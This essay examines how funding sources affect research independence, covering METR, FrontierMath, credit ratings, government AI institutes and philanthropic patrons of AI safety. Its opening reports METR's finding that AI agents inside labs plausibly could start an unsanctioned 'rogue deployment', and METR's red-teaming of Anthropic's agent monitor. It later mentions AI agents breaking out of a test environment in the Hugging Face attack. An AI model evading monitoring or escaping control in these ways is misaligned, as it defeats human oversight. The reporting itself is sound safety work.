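In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again. The company's public risk report in August had stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),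 METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main result of the four-company study, which was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. They later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

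The May review is more convincing evidence of independence than the finding that AI at Anthropic is advancing twice as fast as before. That finding may alarm the public, but it could also please investors two weeks before a share listing, and it supports Amodei's own case for slowing down. Anthropic had little to gain from the May review, which found that the company's survey was poor and that it had miscounted the answers. However, the review criticised Anthropic's reasoning and did not overturn its conclusion.

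None of this tests whether METR is independent of its patrons, because donors who fear that AI is becoming dangerous will not mind a report that AI companies have been too complacent. METR's 2025 randomised trial was a harder test. Experienced programmers using AI tools took about 19 per cent longer over their tasks, while believing the tools had made them faster. Sceptics used the result to argue that progress in AI was overrated, which was awkward for donors who had funded METR because they expected rapid progress. METR published it and still lists it among its main achievements when it asks for donations. A year later it raised $71 million in six months, so the result does not seem to have deterred donors, though by then METR had also published several more alarming results.

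## Would money from companies, governments or small donors be freer?

Research organisations that want to avoid patrons can sell services to companies, apply for public money or ask thousands of people for small donations. They no longer depend on one family's wishes, but their new funders still decide what to pay for and when to stop.

| | One rich patron | Company fees | Government | Many small donors |
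|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it rewards | Work that fits the patron's beliefs, including odd or early ideas | Work the client can use or advertise | Predictable projects and the government's priorities | Urgent, easily explained causes |
| How suddenly it can stop | At renewal, or when the patron's fortune fails | When the client gives its next job to someone else | After an election, sometimes in the middle of a grant | Slowly, unless many supporters take offence at once |
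| What it seldom funds | Work the patron doubts or finds embarrassing | Research that threatens the client's business | Proposals that reviewers think will fail or politicians dislike | Costly, slow or technical work |
| Who can punish an unwelcome finding | The patron | The client | Ministers, legislators and officials | Supporters who cancel |

### Credit ratings before 2008

The conflict of interest is most direct when a company pays for a judgement of its own products, which is why METR refuses fees from AI developers. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, have the same conflict. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s they have charged the companies and governments that issue the bonds. The economist Lawrence White suggests that one reason for the change was the photocopier, which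 let investors share ratings without paying.

Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to the level of Moody's. The rise was among riskier bonds and those likely to bring in higher fees, where S&P had most to gain by pleasing the issuer. Few studies of funding are designed this well, because the same agency did the same work before and after the payer changed, and Moody's provided a comparison throughout. The ratings alone do not show which agency was more accurate.

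The conflict was more serious in the market for mortgage securities. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, ranging from safe to risky. A few large banks supplied much of the rating agencies' business, and one that disliked an agency's provisional rating could go to another. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

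Honest error could explain much of that figure, since few forecasters expected house prices to fall across the whole country. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang looked for other causes. They studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles often made from slices of other loans. A leading agency's model calculated how much of each bundle deserved an AAA rating, but its staff frequently approved a larger share. They tended to add more when the model allowed less. The bundles with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades, so the additions were not correcting errors in the model.

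Rating agencies also seem to have treated large customers better. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012) that mortgage securities from large issuers lost more value than similarly rated securities from small issuers, mainly among those sold between 2004 and 2006. Investors had demanded higher returns on the large issuers' securities from the start, so some apparently suspected the ratings were generous.

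An issuer could punish a strict rating agency at once by taking its next deal elsewhere, but penalties for lenient ratings took years. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. The most important question was whether mortgage securities as a whole were dangerous, and no issuer had a reason to commission a study of it.

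A competitor with different customers can reduce the problem. Han Xia's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014) found that S&P's ratings responded better to changes in companies' credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to rate those companies too. S&P still took its fees from issuers, but investors could now compare its ratings with those of an agency that did not.

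### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A company that pays for research may also gain rights over the data and over what the researchers can disclose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, accepted such terms when it created FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard test, of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders for the full set and reached an agreement with OpenAI.

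Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing OpenAI's support. On 20 December OpenAI said its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 per cent on the benchmark, when the previous best was 2.0 per cent. Epoch disclosed the support the same day. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not acknowledged the company. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and The Decoder reported the post's claim that they did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

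Epoch AI published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a private check. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

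Epoch's contract with OpenAI also required it to get permission before telling the public that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked before the November launch but received an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so Epoch was responsible for keeping that from them. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they took part.

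OpenAI said it had not trained o3 on the problems, and it had verbally promised Epoch not to use them for training. No evidence has emerged that it broke this promise. But when OpenAI announced the score, Epoch could not verify it, because the private check did not yet exist. Access to the problems could also help a developer that did not cheat, because its staff could see which kinds of mathematics their model got wrong and concentrate on those, while a rival without the solutions could not.

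Epoch's later conduct is evidence in its favour. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10 per cent, well below the figure in OpenAI's announcement. Epoch suggested innocent explanations, such as OpenAI's test using more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model differed from the earlier one. But the lower score was still awkward for OpenAI, which had commissioned further problems from Epoch. Epoch was protected here because the agreement had let it publish scores from the start. The funding is also easier to discover now. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's results, notes that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

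Companies also influence safety research by choosing which areas to support. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a fundraising page for a fund that supports outside researchers, argues that AI companies favour work suited to their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities. It lists alignment theory and the study of how small models work internally among the areas they neglect. The fund benefits if donors accept this argument, but the pattern is plausible even if the companies are acting in good faith. A company with the largest models will naturally study questions that require them, and it has little reason to train newcomers who may go to work for a rival.

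### Accenture's contract with Anthropic

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to that between a rating agency and an issuer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead an embedded evaluation of its models. They would attack the models to find weaknesses, test the safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That figure covers investment in building capacity, so it is not a measure of Accenture's fee.

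Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could easily survive losing this contract, which a small nonprofit with one client could not. But it has other business with Anthropic to protect. Stanciuc reports that no other customer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on as large a scale. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic described a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so a severe report on Claude might put off its own clients. But it also has some reason to be strict, because clients will blame Accenture if a model it recommended goes wrong.

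Anthropic said it was paying Accenture itself because the pooled or government funding it preferred did not yet exist. It deserves credit for saying so, but the arrangement still lets it choose the evaluator, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. Rating agencies at least had many issuers as customers, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that lost one of them would have few others to turn to.

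### Government money

A government can pay for research that no company wants and pass laws that compel companies to cooperate. Governments are the usual funders of basic science for these reasons. The United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and both institutes soon changed direction for political reasons.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It still had a budget of about £66 million a year and remained the best-funded body of its kind. On the day of the renaming, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. A government that hopes to attract AI companies has its own conflict of interest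 when its staff evaluate those companies' models.

The American institute began with up to $10 million and was much more exposed to a change of president. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. Wired reported the next month that new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to test models for security risks and to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. Its researchers could continue some of their technical work, but a finding that supported strict regulation would now have embarrassed the department that employed them.

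Staffing is another weakness of government institutes. Alexander Berger of Coefficient told Smith in 2026 that institutes in several countries had struggled to keep staff. AI companies can pay far more than a civil service, and experts may not want to stay through repeated changes of name and purpose. Berger's organisation benefits from the view that government is unreliable, but the American institute's first two years support his claim.

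Public money can stop abruptly. During 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation cancelled thousands of grants, many of them for research on subjects the administration opposed, such as diversity, gender identity and misinformation. An analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that the NIH cancellations affected 383 clinical trials with more than 74,000 participants. In June a federal judge ruled that hundreds of the cancellations were illegal, but in August the Supreme Court allowed the NIH to withhold the money while the case continued, saying that disputes over grant payments belonged in a different court.

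An executive order that month directed agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants and to write terms that let the government end a grant when its priorities change. The administration also used grants to pressure whole universities. It froze about $2.2 billion for Harvard in April 2025 after the university rejected demands about admissions, hiring and the oversight of its departments. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful in September. Harvard scientists whose work had nothing to do with the dispute lost months of funding.

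However, Harvard had a legal right to challenge the government, while a grantee whose funding Good Ventures declines to renew has no such right. Congress can also overrule a president. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026, less than half its previous budget, but Congress gave the foundation $8.75 billion.

Legislators can punish an agency for a finding. In 1993 a study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of being killed there. The gun lobby objected, and in 1996 Congress barred the agency from using injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, exactly what the agency had spent on firearm research the year before. The law did not forbid the research, but officials could not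 be sure what counted as promotion, and the CDC funded very little firearm research for two decades. Congress resumed dedicated funding only at the end of 2019. No patron in the AI safety cases has suppressed a subject so widely or for so long, because researchers refused by one patron could try others.

Public grants also tend to favour cautious projects, even when no politician takes an interest. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it very unlikely to work. Capecchi put most of the grant into the third project and later shared a Nobel Prize for the results. He wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if it had failed. *The case of philanthropy* argues that scientists know the NIH rewards "safety and predictability",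 and so hesitate to send it risky proposals. Review panels have good reason to ask for early results, since they must justify spending taxpayers' money, but the most original work may not have any yet.

### Many small donors

An organisation funded by ten thousand people who each give the same amount has little reason to change a report because one of them asks. If each donor has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, the organisation will lose about 1,000 of them. In about 95 years out of 100 the loss will be between 940 and 1,060 donors, so the organisation can plan for it.

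Small donors can leave together, because supporters of a cause often react to the same news. In 1977 and 1978 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, defended the right of American Nazis to march in Skokie, a Chicago suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived. Tens of thousands of members left. The ACLU continued the case and survived, which might have been harder if the same share of its income had come from one offended patron who could also call the board. A research group that published a finding its supporters hated could lose donors in the same way.

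Alarm can bring in supporters just as quickly. In January 2017, after President Trump restricted travel from several mainly Muslim countries, the ACLU raised about $24 million online in one weekend, roughly six times its usual online total for a year. The group was responding to a real event in its own field, and nothing suggests that it exaggerated. But any organisation that depends on small gifts will notice which messages bring in money. Claire Robertson and colleagues measured a related effect in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023). They used experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length increased the rate of clicks by 2.3 per cent. Clicking is free, so the experiments do not show how donors behave, though fundraisers also have to win attention first.

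Supporters also tend to join because they already hold a view. A campaign group would find it hard to announce that the danger from AI had fallen if its members fear AI, or that it had grown if they think the fear absurd. A patron may have equally firm views, but a researcher can sometimes go through contrary evidence with one person. That isn't possible with ten thousand members, most of whom will read only the headline of an email.

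Small donors may not be good at telling strong research from weak. In *Crowdfunding Scientific Research* (2019), Henry Sauermann, Chiara Franzoni and Kourosh Shafi examined more than 700 appeals on Experiment.com, where scientists ask the public for money. Students and junior researchers were more likely to reach their targets than senior scientists, and women more likely than men. A scientist's earlier publications had little relationship with success. This could help newcomers whom a grant panel would overlook, but it could also mean that donors are swayed by a good video. Most projects sought only a few thousand dollars, so the study is weak evidence about who could persuade the public to fund a laboratory.

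Scale is the main obstacle to funding AI safety research through small donations. METR would have needed 710,000 gifts of $100 to match the $71 million it raised in six months. Lightcone can appeal to the daily users of its website, but METR evaluates AI models, and few members of the public have ever read such an evaluation.

Subscriptions work better when the research is directly useful to the people who pay for it. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* has tested products since 1936 with money from readers and donors. It takes no advertising and buys the goods in ordinary shops, so a manufacturer that gets a bad review cannot withdraw money or access. An AI evaluator could copy part of this by paying for public models like any other customer, but it could not get Anthropic's internal records that way. It also wants everyone to read its warnings, including people who have not paid. Rating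 agencies faced a similar problem when investors began to photocopy their books.

### Patience and the Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and their co-author Gustavo Manso compared Howard Hughes and NIH biologists to test whether other scientists would take more risks, as Capecchi did, if their funders allowed it. They followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The institute, a charity founded by the aviation magnate Howard Hughes in 1953, pays scientists to follow their own ideas at their own universities, usually for five years at first, and lets them change direction whenever they like. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project that the scientist has described in advance.

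The institute was more lenient at the first review, when about 15.5 per cent of investigators lost their appointments, than at the second, when 28 per cent of those remaining did. Strong publications improved a scientist's chances at the second review but made no clear difference at the first. Dropped investigators received two more years of funding, so they could look for another funder without closing their laboratories.

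The researchers compared the investigators with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and then relied mostly on the NIH. They used each person's record before 1995 to estimate *p*, the chance that the institute would select them, and excluded anyone who had no close match in the other group. They weighted the remaining prize winners in proportion to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so those who more closely resembled the investigators counted more. For example, a prize winner with a 50 per cent chance of selection counts four times as much as one with a 20 per cent chance. For the first three results below, they compared how much each group's output changed after the investigators were appointed.

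| Papers published | Hughes investigators relative to similar scientists |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than any the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The increase in failures makes the study more persuasive. If the institute had only picked better scientists, they should have had more successes and fewer failures, but we would expect people taking larger risks to have more of both. As the investigators moved to newer subjects, scientists in a wider range of journals cited their work. The two groups' output was much the same for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme after three years would have concluded it had made no difference.

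The proposed cause is the terms of the funding. Manso had argued in earlier theoretical work that people explore new ideas when their employer tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Private wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because the comparison scientists also had prizes from charitable trusts such as Pew and Packard. Those prizes were single grants, which left the scientists dependent on the NIH for the rest of their careers. A government could be as patient as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, and a private patron who demanded results within a year would lose the benefit. Howard Hughes had died in 1976, so the institute's investigators had no living patron whose opinions they needed to guess.

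The study cannot rule out every other explanation. The institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Its investigators also had larger budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH money. All of them were exceptional before their appointment, so the same freedom might do less for an average laboratory. Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026), in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, add that awards to individuals can reinforce the advantages of people who are already successful. They still think private funders are well placed to experiment with such terms, because these funders answer to fewer people than a public agency does. They work for a centre that advises philanthropists, which gives them an interest in that conclusion, but the Hughes institute did run such an experiment for decades.

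### Acting early and without a majority

In the interview with Smith, Berger argues more broadly that philanthropy can pay for public goods before a government is ready to act, and build a group of experts whom regulators can later hire. His main example is AI safety, which Coefficient began to fund about ten years ago, when many people found the subject strange. When OpenAI needed outside investigators in 2026, Redwood already existed because a patron had paid for it.

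He also thinks philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical argument but no prospect of winning a majority vote and no paying customers. Farm animal welfare is one, since animals can't vote or buy anything. Global health is another, because most of the people it helps live outside the donor's country and are too poor to attract companies. He gives a similar reason for spending less on American democracy, which he considers important but less neglected.

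In the early 1950s the US government avoided research on birth control, and drug companies feared boycotts. Katharine McCormick, a biologist by training who had married into a farm machinery fortune, paid for most of the work on the contraceptive pill by Gregory Pincus and his colleagues, about $2 million in all. American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. But the largest early trials, in Puerto Rico, used much higher doses than modern pills contain, and the researchers told the women little about the risks and played down their side effects. McCormick could fund the work because she didn't need the support of voters or customers, but this also meant that very few people were in a position to object.

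Berger's own evidence has a similar limit. He says that Coefficient's early bets on AI "have aged really well", and the attack on Hugging Face supports his claim. However, people remember successful early bets more readily than failed ones, and a full assessment would also count the unusual causes that a patron backed and that failed or were abandoned. Berger told Smith that being weird is a disadvantage but also a healthy role for philanthropy. When Good Ventures left several unusual causes in 2024, some of the researchers working on them found no company, government or crowd of small donors ready to replace it.

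His hope that regulators will hire the experts Coefficient has supported also has a drawback. If one patron has paid for most of a field's training and early careers, a government that recruits from that field will hire people the patron's advisers selected. They may be the best available, and without the patron there might be nobody to hire. But they would bring their shared assumptions to an agency that citizens expect to be independent of any private donor.

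## Who decides what gets studied?

A field can publish only sound findings and still neglect important questions, because somebody has to decide which studies to pay for. This concern is separate from bias, and more reliable findings wouldn't settle it, since a critic may accept every finding and still ask who chose the questions. Even if Coefficient Giving's staff had excellent judgement and their grantees followed the evidence, one couple's fortune would still largely determine how much anyone learns about AI systems that escape control, compared with AI systems that put people out of work.

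Americans were already arguing about this when the Rockefeller Foundation was less than two years old.

### The Walsh Commission

On 20 April 1914, National Guard troops and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About 20 people died, including 11 children. This Is Canadiana's *The Canadian Prime Minister Who Saved The Richest Family In America* gives estimates of 69 to 199 deaths for the whole conflict. The Rockefeller family was the largest shareholder in the main mining company, and many people blamed John D. Rockefeller Jr., who sat on its board.

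Rockefeller Jr. also led the Rockefeller Foundation, which had opened in 1913 with his father's money. A few months after the massacre, the foundation hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister and later prime minister, to study relations between workers and employers. King also advised Rockefeller on what to do in Colorado and designed a scheme in which miners elected representatives to take complaints to managers. The company still did not recognise the miners' union.

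King's research could suit his patron without falsifying anything, because he asked how employers and workers could avoid conflict. That was a natural question for an owner whose company had just been through a deadly strike. A union might have paid someone to ask why the owners could refuse to bargain with it. Both questions deserved an answer, but the miners had no foundation to pay for research into theirs.

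Congress had set up a Commission on Industrial Relations in 1912, under the lawyer Frank Walsh, to investigate labour unrest. Walsh questioned Rockefeller in public for three days, in what the journalist Walter Lippmann called "an atmosphere of no quarter", according to Akarinohon's *Commission on Industrial Relations*. He asked about the foundation as well as the mines. When Rockefeller, a party to the dispute, testified again in May 1915, King, the foundation's expert on labour relations, came with him, according to a New York Times report reprinted by History Matters.

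Besides knowing where the money came from, Walsh had obtained letters between Rockefeller and the company's managers. New Politics' *Assessing One of America’s Great Labor Progressives* credits him with exposing Rockefeller's "direct hand" in events around the massacre. Other witnesses objected to foundations in principle. John Haynes Holmes, a minister, told the commission that a foundation was "repugnant to the whole idea of a democratic society", however good its intentions.

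The commissioners could not agree and published three reports. The one that Walsh and the three union members signed calculated that the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations had at least $13.5 million a year to spend, twice what the federal government spent on education and social services. It proposed that any foundation with more than $1 million and broad purposes should need a federal charter that capped its size and required annual reports to Congress. Five of the nine commissioners backed a different report, and Congress never passed the proposal. But the Rockefeller Foundation became wary, and for years it avoided running its own research on disputed economic questions. It gave money to outside institutes instead. The institutes kept control of their findings, but the foundation still chose which institutes to fund.

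### Did Rockefeller money make molecular biology?

The same foundation's influence on biology had much better results. In 1932 it put Warren Weaver, a mathematician, in charge of its natural science grants. Weaver cut the foundation's general support for physics, chemistry and mathematics and used the money to bring the methods of those subjects into biology. In a 1938 report he called the new field "molecular biology". By 1959 the foundation had spent about $25 million on the field in the United States, much of it on teams with expensive instruments such as the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast.

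Historians disagree about how far Weaver and his trustees shaped the science. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), argued that the foundation's leaders wanted a biology that could explain human behaviour and eventually help control it. Weaver had asked in 1934 whether genetics might let people "breed, in the future, superior men". Kay thought the leading scientists already shared an outlook with their patrons, rather than taking orders from them. She also thought the money made studying life through large molecules, above all proteins, look like the obvious approach.

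Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) gave the scientists a larger role. Kohler described Weaver travelling between laboratories, listening to what researchers wanted and bargaining with them over projects. In his account, the foundation's managers were brokers who had to satisfy both trustees who hoped for social benefits and scientists who wanted equipment, and neither group fully determined the resulting plans.

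Kay's evidence is strongest on why the foundation wanted the programme, and Kohler's on how it chose individual grants. A patron's grand purpose can have little effect on the experiments it funds, but in both accounts Weaver made the decision that mattered most for the agenda, which was to fund this part of biology and stop funding others. Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller support, so he evidently chose a productive field.

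The prizes don't measure what biology lost when the foundation rejected a proposal. In the 1930s it turned down a plan by Joseph Needham and other Cambridge scientists for an institute to apply mathematics, physics and chemistry to the growth of embryos. The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation was more willing to give biologists tools from physics than to support new ideas in biology. The institute might have achieved a great deal or nothing, so nobody can compare it with the laboratories Weaver funded.

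### How patrons set AI safety's agenda

AI safety had even fewer early patrons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013) in 2000 and soon came to believe that an AI cleverer than people might destroy them. Few academics studied the question. The institute's staff had few of the usual credentials, so a government review panel would probably have refused to fund them. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the institute's best-known donor in the mid-2000s, and Jaan Tallinn began donating a few years later.

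| Date | Patron | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the mid-2000s | Thiel | Singularity Institute | More than $1m in total |
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10m |
| 2016 | Moskovitz and Tuna | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6m |
| 2017 | Moskovitz and Tuna | OpenAI | $30m |
| 2019 | Moskovitz and Tuna | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55m |

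Elon Musk's gift, made months before he helped to fund OpenAI, brought the subject into universities. Nearly 300 teams applied for the money through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded. In July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Some funded work on superhuman AI, but others covered autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI and systems that could explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, added $1.2 million.

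Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger from AI and made it a priority, but he and his advisers still had doubts about the institute's work, which was mostly mathematics about idealised reasoning machines. Most of their early large grants went to universities and to laboratories that built learning systems, which young researchers looking for a salary would have noticed.

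*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) mentions the $30 million for OpenAI as an example of this spending. The money also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, gave it technical advice and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. A small group of friends was therefore helping to decide which approach to AI safety would grow.

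These patrons also helped build the technology they worried about. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and Thiel and Tallinn invested in their company. Thiel has since become a critic of the safety movement. The movement kept its agenda after losing his support because others, above all Moskovitz and Tuna, had by then taken over the funding.

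Their own priorities have shifted a long way towards AI. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, rightly told AFP in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. But Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and its AI grants should make up about half of that.

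### Speculative harms and present ones

Google pushed out the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. She and the philosopher Émile Torres think the patrons chose the wrong questions. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace both the race to build human-level AI and the fear of it to one family of ideas, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading priority). They connect these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They say rich believers funded both the companies that promised to build godlike AI and the institutes that warned about it.

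Gebru and Torres argue that this drew attention and money away from people whom AI was already harming, such as badly paid data labellers, artists whose work companies use without permission, and people treated unfairly by biased software. They also object to the goal of building a machine that is supposed to do everything, arguing that nobody can test it properly the way engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose.

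The funding history supports part of this, since Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy all put money into both AI safety and companies building advanced AI. The link to eugenics is a much weaker basis for judging the research. People can do good work in a field whose early backers had ugly ideas, as happened with Weaver's molecular biology, and someone may fear losing control of AI without sharing any of the seven ideologies in the paper's title.

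In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophe crowds out other worries, using experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. But the experiments measured public opinion, and concern can grow in a way that a grant budget or a doctoral student's time cannot.

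If Moskovitz and Tuna had never become interested in rogue AI, they might have spent the money on more malaria nets rather than on the work Gebru and Torres prefer. The loss of talented people and politicians' attention is more serious, because a researcher who takes a fellowship to study deceptive AI could often have studied biased AI instead. Research on present harms also has wealthy patrons. Gebru's institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller.

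Defenders of the early patrons reply that events have proved the patrons right. After the attack on Hugging Face, Berger told Smith that his colleagues had predicted such things many years earlier. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was at first put off by the movement's interest in AI, told AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

The attack weakens the charge that the patrons paid for speculation. AI agents that break out of a test environment are a present harm, and researchers had spent years preparing for something like this. But the other side's predictions about surveillance, bias and lost work have largely held up too. A successful forecast shows that a question deserved money, but not that it deserved so much more than the others.

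### What democratic theorists object to

Suppose the patrons had divided their money perfectly. Several political philosophers would still have an objection, though they disagree about what it is.

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, opens *Just Giving* (2018) with the dispute before the Walsh Commission. He argues that a large foundation gives rich people a form of public power with almost no accountability. Voters cannot remove its trustees, and it has no customers who could take their business elsewhere. Its grantees seldom criticise it because they want more grants. Taxpayers also subsidise it. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given, a $100 million gift costs the donor $65 million and the treasury $35 million, but the donor decides how all of it is used.

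Reich nevertheless defends foundations on two grounds. They can make public life more varied by supporting things that a majority would not vote for. He puts more weight on the second ground, their role in discovery. Companies need profits soon and politicians need to win the next election, while a foundation can try a risky idea for 20 years. If the experiment works, a government or a business can adopt it, and if it fails, the public has lost relatively little. On this view, a foundation's lack of accountability is useful, provided it really experiments and lets others judge the results.

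Emma Saunders-Hastings focuses more on the relationship between donors and recipients. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) she argues that a gift can be paternalistic even when nobody has to accept it. A donor acts paternalistically when they think other people would decide badly and so substitute their own judgement on matters those people are entitled to decide. The objection holds even if the results are good, because the donor has still treated those people as less than equals.

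Saunders-Hastings's objection does not obviously apply to an AI patron who pays a laboratory to test a hypothesis. It fits better when a patron attaches detailed instructions to a grant because they believe experienced researchers cannot set their own priorities, or pays for a campaign to settle a town's policy on data centres without asking its residents. Her objection therefore gives patrons a reason to prefer unrestricted grants, but it helps them less in deciding which researchers should get them.

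Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021) that citizens of a democracy should settle their most important common affairs together, and that donors can take this power away from them even by doing something popular. If a city depends on a billionaire for its schools, its voters control the schools only as long as the billionaire agrees with them. In AI, this objection applies more strongly to private control over decisions about which models are safe to release than to private research on how to test them. A legislature could adopt, change or reject a test that Redwood or METR invented, as long as it had officials able to understand the choice.

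Defenders of patrons can point out that elected governments were free to fund AI safety before 2015 and mostly did not. Future generations and people in other countries, who also have a stake in AI, cannot vote in American elections. These are good reasons to let patrons act when a government has neglected something, but they give patrons no special claim to keep deciding once the public has taken an interest.

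### Does Reich's defence survive a dominant funder?

Reich's argument from variety is weaker when one funder supplies more than half of a field's philanthropic money, as Coefficient probably still does. His argument from discovery depends on how many people can judge a new idea.

Suppose a funder has a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a strange but good idea deserves a grant. With one funder, the idea has a 30 per cent chance. With five funders who judge independently, its chance of finding at least one backer is 83 per cent:

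1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A single funder with five times the money can support many more of the ideas it likes, but the bigger budget doesn't help an idea that its staff have misjudged. Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to see the value of technical research that a smaller fund was paying for.

Having more funders also makes a bad grant more likely. If each of the five had a 5 per cent chance of funding a project that turned out to be dangerous, such as a study that taught criminals how to misuse AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). A dominant funder can stop such a project by refusing it. This is an advantage in research on weapons or pathogens, but a much smaller one in most work on AI, where a mistaken grant usually does little harm beyond wasting money.

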